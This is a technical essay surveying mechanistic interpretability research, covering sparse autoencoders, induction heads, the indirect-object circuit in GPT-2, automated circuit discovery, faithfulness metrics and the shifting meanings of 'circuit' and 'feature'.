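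Both 2023 groups tried to show that SAEs find more interpretable units than neurons, but their experiments had different strengths. Bricken and colleagues could trace a latent's effect on the output almost exactly, because their model had a single MLP layer followed only by a nearly linear step before the prediction. They worried that findings from such a simple model might not apply to deeper ones, and they cite the other group's work on multilayer transformers as grounds for confidence. That group's positive result was therefore more useful to them than a repeat of their own experiment would have been.

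### Bigger dictionaries, and dictionaries for everyone

In 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI applied SAEs to models in public use. Anthropic's largest dictionary, for Claude 3 Sonnet, had about 34 million latents, roughly 260 times as many as the largest in its 2023 study. OpenAI's largest, for GPT-4, had 16 million. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that many latents found at this scale are much closer to monosemantic than neurons are, and that changing some of them changes the model's behaviour.

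Scale made the method more credible, but both models were closed, so researchers outside the two companies had no access to the models' activations. They could still reuse the companies' methods. OpenAI's included a simpler way to train an SAE, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents for each input and sets the rest to zero.

Open models let groups divide the work more fully. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, released in 2024, is a collection of more than 400 SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, and Llama Scope is a similar collection for Llama-3.1-8B. Gemma Scope 2 followed in 2025 for the Gemma 3 models. Most university groups lack the computing power to train so many SAEs, but they can easily download one. Researchers can also browse published dictionaries on the website Neuronpedia and see which texts activate a given latent.

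These collections pass the test of reuse, since someone who studies a latent from Gemma Scope has to redo the study if that SAE turns out to be faulty. Barez and colleagues note that most of the evidence about different kinds of SAE comes from Llama and Gemma models, and they don't know how far it applies to others. This is an indirect sign of how much researchers depend on published dictionaries. They may simply prefer these models because they are open, but ready-made dictionaries are surely another reason to use them.

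The interpretability company Goodfire also used this work. Its *Understanding and Steering Llama 3* describes training SAEs to split the model's activations into parts that people can often understand, and cites both the Conjecture report and the paper by Huben and colleagues. SAEs had gone from a result on artificial data to part of a product in about two years.

By January 2025, there was a standard account of the stages. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides the reverse engineering of a network into three steps: breaking it into parts, describing what each part does, and testing the descriptions. The work on superposition fits this scheme fairly well. Gemma Scope supplies parts, automatic labelling supplies descriptions, and experiments that change a latent's value test them. The review has 29 authors from 19 organisations, including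 Anthropic, Google DeepMind, MIT and several small nonprofits. This suggests that the groups could at least agree on a list of problems, although the review states that it doesn't represent every author's views.

If a description fails its test, Sharkey and colleagues say, researchers must improve either the description or the original division into parts. This is harder when different groups do different steps. A laboratory that does all three steps itself can quickly retrain the SAE, but a group that downloaded both the SAE and the labels may be unable to tell which caused the failure, and can't easily fix either.

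### Many versions of one tool

Much of the later research went into improving the SAE itself. The original penalty on the total size of the activations weakens latents that ought to be strong, an effect called *shrinkage*, and researchers have proposed a series of alternatives. Barez and colleagues compare the main ones:

| Version | How it keeps most latents at zero | Main advantage or drawback |
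|---|---|---|
| Standard | Penalises the total size of the activations | Simple, but causes shrinkage |
| Gated | Decides separately which latents are active and how strongly | Reduces shrinkage |
| JumpReLU | Learns a threshold for each latent | Best reported reconstruction, but needs the most tuning |
| Top-k | Keeps the *k* strongest latents for each input | No penalty to tune, but every input gets the same number |
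| Batch Top-k | Shares a budget of latents across a batch of inputs | Gives complicated inputs more latents |

These versions are mostly substitutes, since a researcher studying a model needs only one good SAE. The comparisons are more useful than the individual versions because they help everyone choose. But Barez and colleagues complain that new designs appear faster than researchers can study and replicate the existing ones.

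Bricken and colleagues looked for a single measure of a good SAE in 2023 but found none that satisfied them, so they relied partly on reading examples and judging whether a latent made sense. SAEBench, released by a separate group, scores SAEs on eight measures. This made results from different groups comparable, but early comparisons showed that the ranking depends on the measure, so choosing among SAEs remained difficult. Much of the work on new versions had aimed to reconstruct activations more accurately with the same number of latents, but SAEs that do this don't reliably score better on the other measures.

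The number of active latents also affects how many features an SAE recovers. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes a synthetic test with 128 known features. A Top-k SAE recovered 98.4% of them when it kept 20 latents per input, but only 23.4% when it kept 50. The test builds on the 2022 experiments. Researchers could not have seen this failure as clearly in a language model, because they would have had no known features to count.

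*Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) compares SAEs for trained transformers with SAEs for transformers whose weights are still random. The two kinds of SAE had broadly similar interpretability scores across model sizes and layers, even though a random transformer has learned nothing. Some of the apparent structure may come from the text itself, since even random weights pass on patterns in their input. High scores for a published dictionary are therefore weak evidence that it describes what the model has learned. Bricken and colleagues' experiments with the Arabic latent are better evidence, because they tested the latent's effect on the model's predictions.

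### What the dictionaries were good for

If a dictionary lists a model's real working parts, it should help with tasks such as detecting dangerous requests or changing the model's behavior. Google DeepMind had some early evidence on this from steering GPT-2 XL, which means adding a direction to its activations to influence the text it writes. A single latent for anger worked better than an existing steering direction for anger. Results were mixed for a direction that made the model write about weddings, and the SAE's reconstruction of that direction worked slightly less well than the original.

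In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results on a more practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt absent from the training data. The team compared detectors built from SAE latents with *linear probes*, which learn one direction directly from labelled examples. The linear probes generalised better and needed much less compute. The team decided to give SAE research a lower priority, though it still considered SAEs useful for some purposes. The result is strong evidence about the task tested, because the team had also made Gemma Scope and had good reason to want SAEs to do better.

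Other comparisons suggest the same, with reservations. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a benchmark in which researchers tried to make Llama-3.1-8B answer in a chosen language. A direction computed from the difference between average activations scored 84.5, while the SAE version of the same method scored 42.3. The two methods acted on different layers, so the SAE may not account for the whole gap. In text classification, one study found that SAE latents beat the model's ordinary activations, but another found that much of this kind of advantage disappears when the ordinary activations are combined better across tokens.

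The main reply is that these tests use SAEs for the wrong job. If researchers already know what they are looking for and have labelled examples, they can train a probe to detect it directly. An SAE needs no labels and may find something nobody thought to look for. Peng and colleagues made this argument in 2025, and Lamsiyah and colleagues largely accept it. The latter recommend starting with a well-tuned probe for a known target, and see a stronger case for an SAE when researchers can reuse its latents across many questions.

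Whether an SAE saves time over probes depends on how often it is reused. Suppose an SAE takes 100 hours to train and each question then takes one hour, while a probe takes five hours per question because someone has to label examples. The SAE takes less total time only after 25 questions, and the saving is useful only if its answers are as good as the probes'. A group with one question would do better to train a probe. A field that shares its SAEs could reach 25 questions quickly, and a group that downloads one skips the 100 hours of training.

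This reply defends SAEs, but it also narrows the claim of complementarity. DeepMind's evidence suggests that a dictionary does not complement a detector for harmful prompts. Exploring an unfamiliar model is a better candidate for complementary work, but success is harder to measure because nobody knows in advance what a good search should find. I expect the disagreement to last until someone devises a fair test of discovery.

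Barez and colleagues take a similar view of the role of SAEs, which they call a standard tool for finding features, but they list several systematic faults. In a badly tuned SAE, 10–50% of the latents may rarely or never activate. A latent for a general property may also fail to activate on some examples of that property because a more specific latent activates instead, so a researcher who relies on the general one will miss those cases.

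### Would it have happened without the word?

The best evidence that the named hypothesis mattered is that Conjecture's researchers credited the toy-model paper with inspiring their work, and Bricken and colleagues described the independent SAE reports as responses to it. Without that paper, someone would probably still have trained SAEs on language models, since the underlying method is much older and a few researchers had already applied similar methods to neural networks. But two groups might not have done so within the same year, or judged success in such similar terms.

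Personal contact accounts for some of the coordination. Sharkey worked on both the Conjecture report and the later paper by Huben and colleagues. Jeffrey Wu replicated the toy model at OpenAI, helped write its 2024 paper on scaling SAEs, and had joined Anthropic by 2025. McGrath went from DeepMind to Goodfire. People who change employers take a lot of knowledge with them, and they could have explained much of it to new colleagues in any vocabulary.

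The word "superposition" also mattered less once researchers had trained SAEs to share. Barez and colleagues still describe superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, and note that methods like the SAE can find interpretable directions even where there is no superposition. A researcher can download an SAE from Gemma Scope, look up a latent and measure its effect on the model without believing that the model uses superposition.

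## Have findings about circuits accumulated although the word changed its meaning?

Findings about circuits have accumulated, but unevenly. Researchers still use components that others found years ago, and they have steadily improved one another's methods for finding more. Whole circuits are harder to build on, because two groups may mean different things by "circuit" or test their circuits in different ways. The longest chain of reuse began with attention heads in 2021, well before SAEs came into use.

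### Two circuits in one attention head

When Elhage and colleagues carried the word "circuit" over to transformers, they split the work of an attention head into two parts. Its *query-key* (QK) circuit determines which earlier tokens the head attends to. Its *output-value* (OV) circuit determines how attending to a token changes the prediction. In a model with one layer and no MLPs, each circuit is a product of weight matrices:

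QK = W_Eᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K W_E

OV = W_U W_O W_V W_E

Here W_E converts a token into the numbers that enter the residual stream, W_U converts the residual stream into a score for each possible next token, and the other four matrices belong to the head. Multiplying the matrices gives two tables, each with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. One table gives how strongly "in" attends to "keep", and the other gives how much attending to "keep" promotes "mind". With about 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion values, so researchers search for the largest entries.

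The split also explains some odd mistakes. Suppose a head has learned to promote "mind" after "keep … in" and "bay" after "keep … at". Both "in" and "at" must attend to "keep", and attending to "keep" must promote both "mind" and "bay". The OV table does not depend on which token is attending, so the head also promotes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found errors like this in their models.

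### Induction heads

Two-layer models can do something more powerful. Suppose the word "Dursleys" appears in a text, split into the tokens "D", "urs" and "leys". Later, the model reads "D" and "urs" again and must predict the next token.

1. In the first layer, a *previous-token head* copies information about each token to the position after it. The position of the first "leys" now holds the information that "urs" came before it.
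2. In the second layer, an *induction head* at the second "urs" searches for a position that "urs" came before. It finds the first "leys" and attends to it.
3. The induction head's OV circuit raises the score of the token it attends to, so the model predicts "leys".

After a sequence A B … A, the two heads together make the model more likely to predict B next, whatever A and B are. A single layer isn't enough, because the induction head relies on information that the previous-token head has already copied. To test this account, Elhage and colleagues gave their model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. Knowing English doesn't help predict such a sequence, but the heads still attended to the right positions.

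In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) asked whether these heads also matter in larger models, and in particular whether they account for most *in-context learning*, by which they meant a model's improvement at predicting tokens as it reads further into a text. First they had to change the definition of an induction head. They admitted that the 2021 paper had been "a bit vague" and had used the name for a cluster of behaviours and mechanisms that tended to occur together. Because the mechanism is hard to read from the weights of a large model with MLPs, they defined an induction head by its behaviour alone, as any head that, on a repeated sequence of random tokens, attends to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence and raises that token's score. They could then investigate separately whether such heads use the mechanism from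 the two-layer model.

This change of meaning did little harm and probably some good. The group announced it, explained why, and gave a test that anyone can run on any transformer.

Using this definition, Olsson and colleagues examined 34 transformers during training and removed attention heads one at a time in more than 50,000 experiments. They scored in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. The score rose abruptly, from below 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (a unit of prediction error), after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens. Induction heads formed in the same period, except in one-layer models, whose scores did not rise abruptly either.

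Two changes that happen together may have a common cause, such as the model learning to combine its layers in general. So the group altered the architecture to let a head search over mixtures of each token and the one before it, which makes the previous-token head unnecessary. One-layer models with this alteration developed in-context learning. In small models without MLPs, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning, but the group had only correlational evidence for the largest models.

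Other researchers have since treated induction heads as a known part of models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which language models had to learn artificial token sequences from context. Switching off the induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance and made a 3-billion-parameter model do much worse. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) cites half a dozen theoretical studies of how induction heads form, and reports that they form more slowly when the context is longer. All of this work would have to change if induction heads turned out not to exist, so it passes the test of reuse.

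### Twenty-six heads that find the right name

The indirect-object circuit is the best-known circuit in a language model. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, completes two-name sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right answer is "Mary". A simple procedure finds it: list the names, cross out any that occur twice, and output the one that's left.

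The researchers worked backwards from the output. Their method, *path patching*, replaces a head's activation with its activation on a sentence containing three unrelated names, but only along chosen routes through the model. If the preference for "Mary" over "John" falls sharply, that route matters. After finding the heads that write the answer, they looked for the heads that influence those, and so on back towards the input.

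They identified 26 heads in seven classes. *Duplicate-token heads* detect that "John" has occurred before. *S-inhibition heads* use that signal to steer attention away from "John". *Name-mover heads* then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output. To check that these heads copy names, the researchers computed what each would write if it attended to a given name. The name was among the top five predictions over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. *Negative name movers* make the right answer less likely, perhaps to prevent overconfidence, and *backup name movers* start copying only when the researchers knock out the regular name movers.

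The two remaining classes are previous-token heads and induction heads. In this task, the induction heads help to signal that "John" is a repeat, rather than predicting the next token. Wang and colleagues could recognise them from earlier researchers' description, but could not learn from it what the heads did in this task. They concluded that a component's main function doesn't always account for everything it does.

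Wang and colleagues also say that they use "circuit" differently from the 2020 definition. Their nodes are parts of the model, in this case attention heads, which they note are coarser than the features used as nodes in 2020. The choice of node also affects how small a circuit looks. The circuit's 26 heads are 18% of the model's 144, but they count each head separately at each position in the sentence, and by that count the circuit is 1.1% of the total.

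*Interpretability in the Wild* proposed three tests for a circuit in this sense. A circuit is *faithful* if it does the task as well as the whole model, *complete* if it contains every node the model uses for the task, and *minimal* if it has no irrelevant nodes. The full model scored "Mary" above "John" by an average of 3.56, and the circuit alone kept 87% of that difference. It did worse on completeness and failed the hardest tests. Neel Nanda, an author of both Anthropic papers on induction heads, still thought highly of it, and in *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild* he called it perhaps the third well-understood circuit in a real model.

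Some of the indirect-object circuit was useful beyond its original task. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, found the same circuit in a larger version of GPT-2 and compared it with the circuit for a different task, in which the model reads a list of coloured objects and has to name the colour of one of them. The two circuits shared about 78% of their attention heads. When the researchers adjusted four heads to behave as they do in the indirect-object task, accuracy on the colour questions rose from 49.6% to 93.7%. They could hardly have chosen those heads without the earlier circuit, which makes this one of the clearest cases of one circuit result making another more valuable.

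### Hand-found circuits as an answer key

Finding the 26 heads by hand took a lot of work, and automating it was the obvious next step. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), by Conmy and colleagues, describes a workflow common to earlier studies, in which researchers choose a behaviour, a dataset and a measure of success, divide the model into units, and patch the units to see which matter. Their algorithm, ACDC, automates the patching. It starts at the output and works backwards, replacing the signal along one connection at a time with the signal from an altered prompt. If the measure changes by less than a set threshold, ACDC deletes the connection.

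Conmy and colleagues tested the algorithm against circuits that researchers had already found by hand. In one test, on a circuit that compares numbers, ACDC kept 68 of roughly 32,000 connections in GPT-2 small, and all 68 were in the hand-found circuit. The earlier studies thus gained a second use that their authors may not have planned, as a way to check an algorithm's results. Conmy was also an author of the indirect-object paper, so this part of the chain depended partly on one person's knowledge.

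ACDC is slow because it reruns the model for every connection. A later method, *edge attribution patching*, estimates the effects of all connections at once. For each connection, it multiplies the difference between the signals on the normal and altered prompts by the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to that signal. Barez and colleagues note that this requires only two forward passes through the model and one backward pass. The estimate can be wrong when effects are strongly non-linear, but Syed, Rager and Conmy (2024) reported that the method outperformed ACDC. They could compare the two methods because both search for the same kind of object.

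An algorithm also scores lower if it finds a connection that the human researchers missed, because the answer key leaves it out. The indirect-object circuit has a known gap of this sort. Wang and colleagues didn't investigate the MLP layers, although the model could no longer do the task when they knocked out every MLP after the first. A method that correctly added MLPs to the circuit would score worse when compared strictly with their list of heads.

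Famous circuits have another weakness as tests now that language models do interpretability research, because an AI agent that seems to discover one may be repeating what it learned from published work. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 describes the indirect-object circuit, with its name-mover and S-inhibition heads, and refers to the published literature. The answer wrongly attributes the work to Anthropic; Wang and colleagues were at Redwood Research and Berkeley.

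### Four meanings of "circuit"

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used SAE latents as the nodes of circuits, instead of whole heads and layers, and estimated the causal effect of one latent on another. The attribution graphs of 2025 also changed the inputs, from a set of prompts for one task to a single prompt.

| Work | Nodes | Edges | Inputs covered | Test of success |
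|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Zoom In* (2020) | Neurons or directions | Weights | Any input | Predict what editing a weight will do, or rebuild the circuit by hand |
| Wang and colleagues (2022) | Attention heads | Effects of one head on another | Sentences from 15 templates | Knock out the rest of the model and see if the circuit still does the task |
| Marks and colleagues (2024) | SAE latents, plus SAE errors | Estimated causal effects | A set of prompts for one task | Measure how much of the model's performance the circuit preserves |
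| Ameisen and colleagues (2025) | Learned units active on the prompt, plus tokens, outputs and errors | Direct effects, with attention held fixed | One prompt | Change units in the original model and see if the output changes as predicted |

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) give an example of the last kind of test in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The attribution graph had a path from Dallas through units for Texas to the answer, "Austin". When they replaced the activity of the Texas units with that of units for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence about how the model answers that prompt and close variants of it, but other questions about geography would need separate evidence.

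Some researchers describe these stages as steady progress towards finer detail. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), a study of models that control robots, describes a sequence from manual patching to ACDC to SAEs, which it credits with "higher-resolution circuit analysis". That is a fair account of the methods, and the graphs of 2025 even depend on a simplification from 2021. Elhage and colleagues showed that a model without MLPs becomes a linear function of its input tokens if one records where every head attends and holds that fixed, so one can add up the contributions of different paths. Barez and colleagues explain that Ameisen's group fixes attention in the same way, so that each edge measures a direct effect.

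"Higher resolution" is a misleading description of the results. The indirect-object circuit consists entirely of attention heads, and its central finding is how the model comes to attend to "Mary" and not "John". An attribution graph for the same sentence would take that attention pattern as given. It might show which units "Mary" activates and how they promote the answer, but in its original form it couldn't explain the choice of name. A researcher therefore can't get the 2022 circuit by removing detail from a 2025 graph, or the graph by adding detail to the circuit. The two are more likely complementary, since each covers something the other leaves out.

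Combining single-prompt circuits into a circuit for a task also loses information. Barez and colleagues explain that researchers studying a task average each connection's effect across many prompts, which reduces noise. But if a connection raises the right answer's score by 1 on half the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other half, its average effect is zero, and it is left out of the circuit even though it matters on every prompt. A connection with a strong average effect may also do nothing on a particular prompt.

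Findings about weights carry over best, because a model's weights are the same for every input. A QK table, for example, applies to any text given to the one-layer model. Induction heads have also carried over well, because since 2022 researchers have been able to identify them with a test that doesn't depend on how anyone defines a circuit.

The indirect-object task has also outlasted the original circuit. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses SAE latents to look for the causes of GPT-2 small's mistakes on the task, which was chosen partly to allow comparison with earlier circuit work. The accuracy figures are evidently not comparable, though, despite the shared task and model. The paper reports 79.7%, whereas Wang and colleagues reported 99.3%. A stricter scoring rule might account for the gap, because Wang and colleagues counted a sentence as correct whenever "Mary" scored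 higher than "John", even if a third word scored higher than both.

### When a score depends on the tester

Groups that agree on the nodes and edges can still disagree about whether a circuit is any good. The usual test is faithfulness, and researchers often calculate it with a formula. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), which looks for circuits that distinguish living from non-living things, uses this one:

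faithfulness = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Each term is the model's preference for the right answer over the wrong one. "Clean" is the preference on a normal prompt, "corrupted" is the preference on an altered prompt, and "patched" is the preference on the altered prompt after the researchers restore the circuit's normal signals. If the three values are 4, 0 and 3.4, faithfulness is 0.85, the minimum the researchers accepted in this study. If they are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.4, faithfulness is 3, which makes no sense as a share of the model's behaviour. Barez and colleagues mention this problem and describe a newer measure that always lies between 0 and 1.

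A more serious difficulty is choosing what to substitute for the activations outside a circuit when testing it on its own. Researchers may use zero, an average, or a value from another prompt. Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results, so they used averages over sentences with three different names. Every sentence in their actual task repeats a name. If they had averaged over those sentences, the average activation of a duplicate-token head would still have carried the information that some name occurs twice. A circuit without any duplicate-token heads would then have received that information from the averages and might have passed as faithful.

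The choice of replacement therefore affects which task the circuit has to perform. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found that seemingly minor changes in method could considerably alter the faithfulness scores of published circuits. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which presents a software toolkit for finding and testing circuits, warns that such changes can reverse the ranking of discovery methods. If one group reports a faithfulness of 0.9 using averages and another reports 0.7 using zeros, nobody can tell from the numbers which circuit is better.

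The word "faithful" has also changed meaning. Wang and colleagues used it for a circuit that does the task as well as the whole model. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit often counts as faithful only if it is both sufficient and necessary for the behaviour, so that removing it impairs the behaviour. A circuit could meet the first definition but not the second if the model has a backup that can do the task when the circuit is removed.

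Backups also allow several circuits to fit one behaviour. If either of two heads can copy the name, a circuit with the first head and a circuit with the second will both do the task. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks on simple logical functions and kept them small enough to list every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour, and that a single circuit could have several interpretations. It is unclear how common this is in large models, where no one can check every candidate. Still, if two groups find different circuits for the same behaviour, their findings don't necessarily contradict each other, and a failure to reproduce the first circuit doesn't prove that it was wrong.

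Faithfulness does not always identify the best of several candidate circuits. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) ran each discovery method 30 times per task, with 100 prompts per run, and compared circuits of the same size from the same method. In some of these comparisons, the more faithful circuit did worse on prompts kept back for testing. A researcher who relied on faithfulness in those cases would have discarded a better circuit that the method had already found.

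These results don't invalidate the earlier findings. Wang and colleagues supported their claims about name movers with attention patterns and copying tests as well as a faithfulness score, and Merullo's group changed four heads and got the improvement it expected. The evidence for a circuit is weaker when it consists only of a faithfulness score.

### Shared tasks and shared code

One response has been to agree on the tests. Mueller, Geiger and 21 colleagues (2025) released *MIB: A Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark*, which scores methods on standard tasks, including the indirect-object task. It treats finding circuits and finding the variables that a model uses as separate problems. Methods in the family of edge attribution patching were among the best at finding circuits. For variables, SAE latents were no better than ordinary neurons. Without a common test, a group could easily have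 reported success with either on a task it chose itself. The benchmark can compare only methods that look for circuits in its sense. *CircuitKIT* responds differently to the disagreement over faithfulness, by reporting several checks side by side instead of a single score.

The circuits within some recent studies can at least be compared with each other. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* applies one improved version of edge attribution patching to four models, from GPT-2 small to Gemma 3 4B, and for each model keeps the smallest circuit that reaches 85% faithfulness. Differences in size between these circuits are therefore unlikely to come from differences in definition. Barez and colleagues also describe a 2026 extension of the method to single prompts, which could let researchers compare a circuit made of heads and MLPs with an attribution graph for the same sentence.

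Attribution graphs spread mainly through shared software. In June 2025, Neuronpedia, the website that hosts published SAEs, announced its first collaboration with Anthropic, on a tool called Circuit Tracer. Two months later, *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) announced a joint review by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode. They replicated and extended the method, and released replacement models and code for training new ones.

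This is strong evidence that the method works outside the company that invented it, though Anthropic took part in the review. It's weaker evidence that the word "circuit" is useful, because anyone who runs the same program gets the same kinds of nodes and edges, whatever they call the result. A group that traces circuits in another way uses the same word but gains much less from the shared code.

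Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) returned to something close to the original meaning of "circuit" in *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits*. They trained language models in which nearly all the weights are zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections, and then looked for the smallest part of a model that could still do a simple task. One task was to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the resulting circuit, one neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double ones. An attention head then copies the type to the end of the string. The nodes are individual neurons and channels, and the edges are individual weights, much as in the curve circuits of 2020.

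The circuit is small enough for readers to follow every step without an SAE or a replacement model. Barez and colleagues confirm that such models have much smaller circuits and more monosemantic neurons, but list unstable training and difficulty with scaling as the main drawbacks. The circuit also shows only one way for a transformer to match quotation marks, and a model trained in the ordinary way may do it differently.

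## How many different things does "feature" mean?

Interpretability researchers use "feature" in at least eight senses. Some concern the input, some the activations and some the computation, while one refers to the output of a particular tool. In simple cases the senses coincide. For example, a curve detector computes a function of the image, responds to a property people understand, lies along a direction in activation space and can be a node in a circuit. Much of what researchers find in language models fits only some of the senses, so the choice of definition affects what counts as a feature and how many there are.

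### Properties of the input

The broadest definition, from the glossary of *Zoom In*, is any scalar function of the input. Elhage and colleagues considered a similar definition in *Toy Models of Superposition* and found it too broad because it includes mixtures. Suppose one function measures how much a picture looks like a cat, and another how much it looks like a car. Their sum and difference are also functions of the picture, and the original two scores can be calculated from them. The definition therefore gives no reason to prefer "cat" and "car" to "cat plus car" and "cat minus car", though Elhage and colleagues thought that only the first pair were really features. The definition also doesn't require the network to compute the function, so the number of pixels with an even value in a photograph is a feature whether or not any network uses it.

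A second option is to define features as properties that people can understand. This fits the examples that first made researchers want the word, but Elhage and colleagues objected that a network may use properties nobody understands yet. If AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, relied on some unknown chemical structure, that structure would count as a feature only once chemists had recognised it. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs* (2025) still describes features as human-interpretable properties that a model's activations encode. The objection is hard to dismiss there, because a model of antibody sequences could well rely on properties that biologists have not identified.

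The third option, which Elhage and colleagues preferred, is that a feature is a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. Curves qualify because good vision models reliably have curve detectors. If a property shows up only in polysemantic neurons, the group hoped that a larger network would give it a neuron of its own. They called this definition "slightly circular" and saw no need to settle on it yet. For example, whether a neuron that fires for cats and cars is dedicated to a single property depends on whether "cat or car" counts as one property, so we need to know what the properties are before we can apply the definition.

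This definition is also hard to test, since nobody can train a sufficiently large version of a leading language model to see which neurons it has. Later work weakened the hope that such a network would give each feature its own neuron. Bricken and colleagues found that neurons can stay polysemantic even without superposition, so a network with enough neurons for every feature might still have some that respond to both cats and cars.

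In their experiments, Elhage and colleagues treated the numbers in the input list as the features, and much theoretical work since has done the same. This approach doesn't help anyone find the features of a trained model.

### Directions and subspaces

Researchers also apply the word to things inside the network. According to the linear representation hypothesis, each feature has a direction, and a layer's activations are the sum

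x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + x₃W₃ + …

where each *W* is a feature's direction and each *x* is the strength with which that feature is present. Elhage and colleagues stress that only this last step is linear. A feature such as "cat" is almost certainly a complicated, non-linear function of the pixels. They also note that whether a representation counts as linear depends on what one takes the features to be. Some apparent counterexamples become linear again if one accepts more exotic features.

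The claim that networks represent features as directions is a hypothesis, which experiments could count against. It is easy to slip into saying that features *are* directions, which makes the hypothesis true by definition. That definition also leaves open which directions are features, because any layer with two or more dimensions has infinitely many and most are presumably of no interest.

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah wrote that the wording in *Toy Models* had conflated the claim that features are one-dimensional with the claim that they behave linearly. He noticed the problem because of work by Engels and colleagues on multidimensional features. He kept the claim about linearity, which he thought much more important. Under his revised definition, a representation is linear if features combine by addition and a feature's vector gets longer as the feature gets more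 intense.

Suppose a model arranges the days of the week in a circle, where the angle gives the day and the distance from the centre gives the intensity. This representation can be linear in Olah's revised sense, but it is unclear how many features it contains. One could count a single two-dimensional feature, two coordinates, or seven days. One could also count infinitely many features, because every angle defines a ray with a fixed meaning. Olah suggests looking for continuity. If the model places "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, this is some evidence for one continuous feature.

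Whether features are countable matters to at least one argument in philosophy. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, asks whether a language model captures a word's meaning through the word's relations to other words or by combining features such as "masculine" and "royal". He defines features as interpretable patterns of activation, and argues that the relational view survives as long as features are countable. Treating every ray as a feature would put that condition in doubt.

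In the position paper *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) define a feature as a subspace, which may be a line, a plane or something larger. The days of the week, for example, would fit into one plane. The subspace can belong to the activations or to a learned redescription of them, such as an SAE's. This definition is as permissive about a network's internals as "any function" is about its inputs. Its clear advantage is that researchers can report a feature without claiming that it means anything, which would need separate evidence.

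### The output of a sparse autoencoder

Joshi and colleagues also list four things that interpretability researchers have called features: individual neurons, directions, SAE latents and components of circuits. They say SAE latents are now the dominant meaning. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) explicitly uses "feature" in this sense, for a unit in the wide layer of an SAE.

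In this sense, there is little reason to disagree about whether something is a feature, since an SAE with 34 million latents has 34 million features. But the researcher chose that number before training, and as Ronge and colleagues point out, the method allows two latents to be so similar that it's hard to say how they differ. It also takes experiments to find out whether different SAEs learn the same latents.

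The usage also changes what some common sentences mean. If a feature is a property that people understand, the phrase "interpretable feature" is redundant. If a feature is an SAE latent, calling it interpretable is a substantial claim, while "SAEs find features" is true by definition. When Bricken and colleagues wrote that they had extracted "interpretable features" from a transformer, their main claim was therefore that the features were interpretable.

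### What the network computes with

Many interpretability researchers would define features as the *computational primitives* of a network's algorithm, the basic variables it uses to compute its answer. Finding them is like recovering the variables of a compiled program. Unlike the previous definitions, this one excludes properties that are present in the activations but not used in the computation. However, it assumes that the network has one clean algorithm to recover, which may not be true.

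Even tiny networks can be difficult to read in this way. Researchers have given three successive accounts of the MLP layer in a small network that does modular addition (the kind used for hours on a clock). They first tried all possible inputs and concluded that the layer multiplies certain sines and cosines together, without explaining how. A later hypothesis was that it uses the identity

xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4

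and approximates each square with straight-line segments. For 3 and 5, the identity gives 16 − 1 = 15. The most recent account is that the layer approximates an integral of trigonometric functions. If "multiply" is a primitive in the first account, it is something the network builds out of simpler steps in the other two. Small networks trained on such tasks are still the only places where anyone can claim with much confidence to have found true primitives.

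In practice, researchers often settle for a looser standard. They call something a feature if it is a noticeable property of the input that the model represents, and if changing the representation changes the model's behaviour in a sensible way. The Texas units that researchers replaced with California units in Claude 3.5 Haiku meet this standard. Ronge and colleagues use a similar two-part test, taken from the philosopher Freiesleben, to decide whether an SAE latent matches a human concept. The latent has to activate when the concept appears in the input, and manipulating the latent has to change the concept's role in the output.

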